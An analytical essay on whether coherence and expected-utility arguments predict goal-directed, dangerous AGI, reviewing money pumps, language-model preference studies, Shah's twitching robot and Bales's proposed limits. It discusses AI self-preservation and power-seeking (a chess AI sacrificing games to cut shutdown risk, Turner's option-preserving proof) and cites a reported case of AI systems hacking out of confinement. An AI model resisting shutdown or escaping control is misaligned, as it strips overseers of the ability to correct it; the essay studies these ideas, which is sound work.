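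Grace also doubts that an inconsistent agent must want to reform. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will pay $2 for an apple and then sell the apple for $1. It has lost a dollar, but it found each trade acceptable, and repeating such trades would make any sum of money as good as any other by its own standards. It could then justify becoming less consistent as easily as becoming more consistent. Bales's successor example raises a similar problem, since an AI with cyclic preferences has something to lose from fixing them. This is a serious difficulty for Omohundro's self-improving AI. It matters less for pressure from developers and competitors, because they can remove a wasteful system even if it has no reason to change.

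### Are language models' preferences consistent?

Researchers can now look for signs of this pressure in real systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They then checked sets of three outcomes for cycles. Random choices would make a quarter of these sets cyclic, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

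These results fit the idea that more capable systems have more consistent preferences, but the method hides some inconsistency. Models sometimes choose whichever option is labeled "A", even after the researchers swap the options. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders and treat this pattern as a sign of indifference, which makes a utility function fit the answers better. But the pattern could equally be a preferential gap, which would look the same in a forced choice. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to improve one option slightly and see whether the model still chose by label.

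Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. No model preferred a portfolio that was worse on both counts, and transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1. But when the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to one of the original two, it changed how strongly models favoured one of those two over the other, when it should have made no difference. Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom about gambles.

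Models did worse on a more demanding test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, models kept the whole order intact in only 59.5% of cases, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, did so in 80.1%. Yet when models compared the versions directly, they ranked them correctly about 97% of the time.

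This test is strict, since choosing a better version even one time fewer in 20 counts as a failure, and such a small dip may not give anyone a way to extract money. Even so, the results weaken the claim that consistency rises with scale. With reasoning off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model kept the order in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores but lowered GLM-4.5's. The contrast with *Utility Engineering* also fits Bales's suggestion about complicated preferences, because the failures appeared when the options differed only slightly.

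A model can also be inconsistent about the preferences of someone it acts for. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that the person would pay £50 for a tent and £30 for a lamp, it should also estimate that they would pay £20 to swap the lamp for the tent. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. A shopping agent that relied on such answers could waste its user's money even if its own preferences were consistent.

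All these studies rely on what models say they would choose, which may have little influence on what they do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that a single ranking predicted 94.4% of seven models' choices between outcomes. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time. If a stated preference doesn't affect a model's actions, nobody can use it to exploit the model, and developers gain little by making it consistent.

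In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "incoherence" in another sense. They gave models the same task many times and measured how much of the models' error came from random variation rather than from consistent mistakes. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose wrong answers average out to the right one scores 1. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but sometimes more incoherent on hard ones.

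This is evidence about whether AI will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by making erratic mistakes, but it doesn't measure violations of the axioms. A model could score 0 while having perfectly stable cyclic preferences. A model that changes its mind at random may pay for a swap and then pay to reverse it, but it isn't exploitable in Bales's sense because no trader can be sure it will do this.

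The closest thing to a real money pump comes from a study of beliefs. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a share's return would fall within various ranges, and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. A bettor could buy bets on the separate ranges, sell the same amount of the combined bet, and keep the difference whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked against the most consistent model to about 20% against the least consistent.

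More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, as the case for Avoidance would predict. But a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome can be perfectly consistent without being accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that larger models appeared more consistent at least partly because they were "more confidently degenerate".

Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate conversation. When they asked the most consistent model all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. The model could make its answers consistent when it gave them together, so a trader would do better spreading the bets across conversations that share no memory. Thornley's policy for agents with preferential gaps has the same weakness, because an AI can follow it only if it remembers what it turned down.

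## Would knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility tell us what it will do?

Suppose the first two premises were true, and an AGI did act as if maximizing expected utility. According to the Informativeness premise, knowing this would help people predict what the AGI will do. Bales calls the premise false "in the most extreme way possible", because any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some choice of utilities and probabilities.

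### Any behaviour fits

The agent in the fruit money pump, which pays three pennies to get back its own apple, looks like a clear counterexample only if we leave dates out of the outcomes. Suppose we add them, so that the agent prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences concern six different outcomes, so they can't form a cycle.

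One utility function that fits the three trades assigns 1 unit each to a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, 0 to any other fruit at those times, and 0.1 to each penny. Making the trades yields 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 units, while keeping the apple throughout yields only 1, so the agent that seemed to waste its money was maximizing utility.

Some real behaviour calls for this kind of description. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris, so the airline hasn't money-pumped them.

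Bales's general recipe is to give positive utility to each action the agent actually takes and 0 to everything else. Philosophers, including Philip Pettit and John Broome, were discussing related problems in the early 1990s. Fixing the utility function isn't enough, because we have similar freedom in choosing the probabilities. Suppose an agent values only money but throws its wages down a well. If we can attribute any beliefs we like to it, we can say it is maximizing its expected wealth because it is sure the well will pay back double.

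### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, had already given a formal version of the recipe. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history, where a history is the full sequence of events and actions up to that point. For any policy, define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

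An agent that follows the policy gets 1 unit at every step, and no other behaviour can do better.

This needs a small correction if the agent can stop running. Suppose the policy leads to shutdown after step 3, for a total of 3 units. An agent that departed from the policy at step 3 and survived to step 100 could collect 2 units before the departure and 97 after. A commenter who had used the same construction in an earlier paper suggested giving no utility after the first departure, which cuts that agent's total to 2. Shah agreed and explained that he had been assuming an agent that runs forever.

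Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. All three maximize expected utility in the as-if sense, and nobody can exploit them. But none is goal-directed in the ordinary sense of acting to bring something about.

Shah answers the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent by saying that it could be, in principle. It might have an accurate model of the world and know how to achieve many things without this knowledge affecting its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the axioms.

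### States and histories

The construction works because it assigns utility to histories rather than to world-states, which are snapshots of the world at one time. The fruit trader starts with an apple and 10p and ends with an apple and 7p. If it cares only about the final state and prefers more money to less, its trades are a mistake. But if it cares about histories, it never returns to its starting point, because its history now includes the trades.

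The theory would be informative if we assumed that an AI cares only about states, but Shah sees no reason to assume this. Utilities over states also leave out things that matter to people. Two runners may end up with identical medals, one by winning the race and the other by bribing the judges. We could add a record of the bribe to the state, but the more of the past a state includes, the more it resembles a history.

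The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem works with either choice because it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. Shah regards the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 100 possible outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 100 outcomes describes them all. There are also infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, and 100 numbers can describe an agent's choices among them if the agent satisfies the axioms.

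Expected utility theory can therefore fail a test once someone has fixed the outcomes. The researchers could find inconsistencies in language models because they had listed the outcomes in advance. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem rules out some behaviour because it assumes the agent cares only about the final state.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related difficulty in 2019. The theorem concerns hypothetical choices that an agent would make at a single moment between gambles with known probabilities, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about what agents do over time, when they have to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, an agent that chooses a carrot today and an apple tomorrow hasn't faced the same choice twice.

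### What Shah concludes about goals

Shah's post argues only against the claim that any intelligent agent must have goals, which he distinguishes from the claim that humans are likely to build agents with goals. In a later review of the post, he wrote that people probably will build goal-directed AI, but that the theorem, which describes how an agent with goals should reason, doesn't support this prediction. He also expects that an AI with an explicitly programmed utility function would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple.

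He asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But the axioms about gambles have almost nothing to apply to there, and the theorem requires little more than transitive choices. It would be very strange if transitivity alone implied that an AI would take over the world.

The same problem affects the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives each history either 1 or 0, and its designer accidentally gives a 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the only resulting harm is a stubbed toe. The warning makes more sense for a function built on broad concepts such as human happiness, where one mistake affects a huge number of cases. People who give the warning already assume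 that the AI has goals of this kind.

### Would training remove odd preferences?

Years later, in a comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky replied that the objection doesn't account for how the argument works in practice. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that led to higher scores more likely. If the score depends on later outcomes, going in circles lowers it. A system scored on its final possessions would learn not to make the fruit trades. A preference for histories that contain circular trades is mathematically possible, but training would remove it.

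Yudkowsky thinks that this also explains why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. As evidence from AI, he cites the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI systems hacked their way out of confinement. He argues that systems with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek things like resources and survival. Shah's point was that the second part depends on the first. A very competent agent might simply want to avoid planning and act at random, which it could do without seeking power. The commenter agreed that training on outcomes is a perfectly good reason to believe the first part, but said that this is a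 prediction about what developers will do, and that Yudkowsky's earlier writings had tended to assume it without argument.

Shah had already moved some way towards Yudkowsky's view. When he wrote the post, he doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would lead to AGI. He later thought this more likely, so he also thought powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed. He still didn't think it was clear that this kind of training produces goals.

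Both sides can accept that the axioms don't imply goals and that training on outcomes encourages goals, but they still disagree about how completely training removes other preferences. In the same discussion, one participant imagined a class of teenagers playing a stock market game who don't care about the pretend money and only want the prices to show funny numbers, so they ignore obvious chances to make a profit. Another replied that these players would soon run out of money and leave the market to people who trade consistently. That reply holds in a market because players who lose their money have to stop, whereas in AI training the developers choose what to penalize.

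Some researchers penalize agents for how they reach an outcome, as well as for bad outcomes. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, consider agents that do tasks such as making phone calls for people. These agents should keep to business hours and shouldn't repeatedly call someone who doesn't answer. Rewarding outcomes alone can't teach this, because breaking such rules often makes the agent look more successful. Li and Shi therefore penalize unwanted steps and reward the final result. An agent that learns these rules has something like a preference over histories, since it would rather get the same result from a call at 3 p.m. than from one at 3 a.m.

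Yudkowsky's reply therefore works against the fruit trader example, because hardly anyone would train an AI in a way that rewards pointless trades. But it doesn't show that advanced AI will care only about outcomes. Training on outcomes tends to remove preferences that lower the score. It has much less effect on preferences that don't, such as a preference for one of several routes that work equally well. The commenter who answered Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks the lack of a proof matters for people trying to make AI safe.

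### Limiting the utility function

Bales would repair the premise by limiting the utility functions we can attribute to an AGI. Saying that an AGI maximizes expected utility would then mean that it does so for some function of a specified kind, which rules out a lot of behaviour. The probabilities we attribute to it need limits too. We might assume, for example, that an AGI's beliefs are fairly well calibrated, so that things it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This rules out the agent that is sure the well will double its wages.

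The repair makes the EU argument less appealing, because part of its appeal was that it seemed to offer predictions from very few assumptions. Now we need to know a lot about AGI before we can use the argument.

We can't learn enough about a system's utility function by observing its past behaviour. Suppose a robot has twitched for an hour. One function that fits this behaviour assigns 1 unit of utility to every twitch, forever. A robot that maximized this function would protect itself from breakdown, because a broken robot can't twitch, and a commenter on Shah's post worried that it might seize resources to do so. Shah answered that his robot is a random number generator connected to motors, so it would do nothing to protect itself. If it broke down, its behaviour would fit a function that assigned utility to breaking at exactly that moment. Both functions fit the first hour equally well,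 but they lead to opposite predictions about whether the robot will protect itself afterwards.

Bales suggests two ways to narrow the choice. If developers build AGI with descendants of current methods, studying current systems may show what kinds of goals those methods produce. Alternatively, we might expect AGI to have fairly simple utility functions, because they are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity.

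Simplicity counts against many of the odd utility functions. If an agent can observe any of ten things at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations after 100 steps, and no machine could store a separate, arbitrary action for each. But a random number generator connected to motors is very simple, so simplicity alone doesn't give an agent goals.

Bales's example of a goal that counts every chess win equally shows how the right limits could help us predict what an AI will do. Suppose we have good evidence that an AI has this goal. It wins 1,000 games a day, and at the end of each day there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good, so it can expect to run for 100 days and win 100,000 games. Halving the daily risk would double its expected wins to 200,000, so it would give up a week of chess to do this. We can therefore predict that it will try to survive and, by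 the same reasoning, to acquire resources, if it believes it can.

Some researchers have tried to show that most goals lead to similar behaviour. In a comment on Shah's post, the AI researcher Alex Turner describes a proof that, when rewards are assigned to states at random, a farsighted agent usually does best by keeping more final states within reach. For example, suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice of three. If all four rewards come from the same random distribution, the best one is on the right three times out of four. Being switched off usually closes off options, so most such agents would avoid it. But Turner's proof assumes that rewards attach to states, which Shah questioned. Turner also acknowledges that real developers don't pick rewards at random, but doesn't think this matters much.

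Another commenter on the post pointed out that real chess programs play far better than any human, yet nobody has seen one shut down other programs on its computer to get more memory. This is probably because an ordinary chess program searches only through chess moves. Its goal covers only the board, and we couldn't have learned that just from knowing that it is excellent at chess.

Arepo (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Instrumental convergence is the idea behind Omohundro's drives, that agents with very different goals will seek the same things. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, argues that people have defined the idea too vaguely to yield meaningful predictions about the real world. This complaint doesn't apply to the imaginary chess AI, because its goal and options are both explicit, but it is hard to tell whether a real system has a goal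 like that.

### Using several models

If predictions depend so heavily on an AI's goals, expected utility theory may add little once we know those goals. Bales takes seriously the possibility that it is enough to know whether an AGI has goals in some broad sense, whether it pursues them sensibly, and what they are. In the chess example, most of the prediction follows from the AI's desire for unlimited wins. Expected utility theory adds an estimate of how much the AI would give up to reduce a given risk of shutdown.

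Bales still wouldn't abandon expected utility theory, but recommends using several models side by side. Informal ideas about goals could help where the mathematics is too rigid. Game theory, which studies how agents respond to one another's choices, could model dealings between AIs, humans and institutions. Bales also mentions predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science on which the brain predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. Each model would provide some evidence about how AGI will behave, though Bales expects all of them to simplify and some to mislead.
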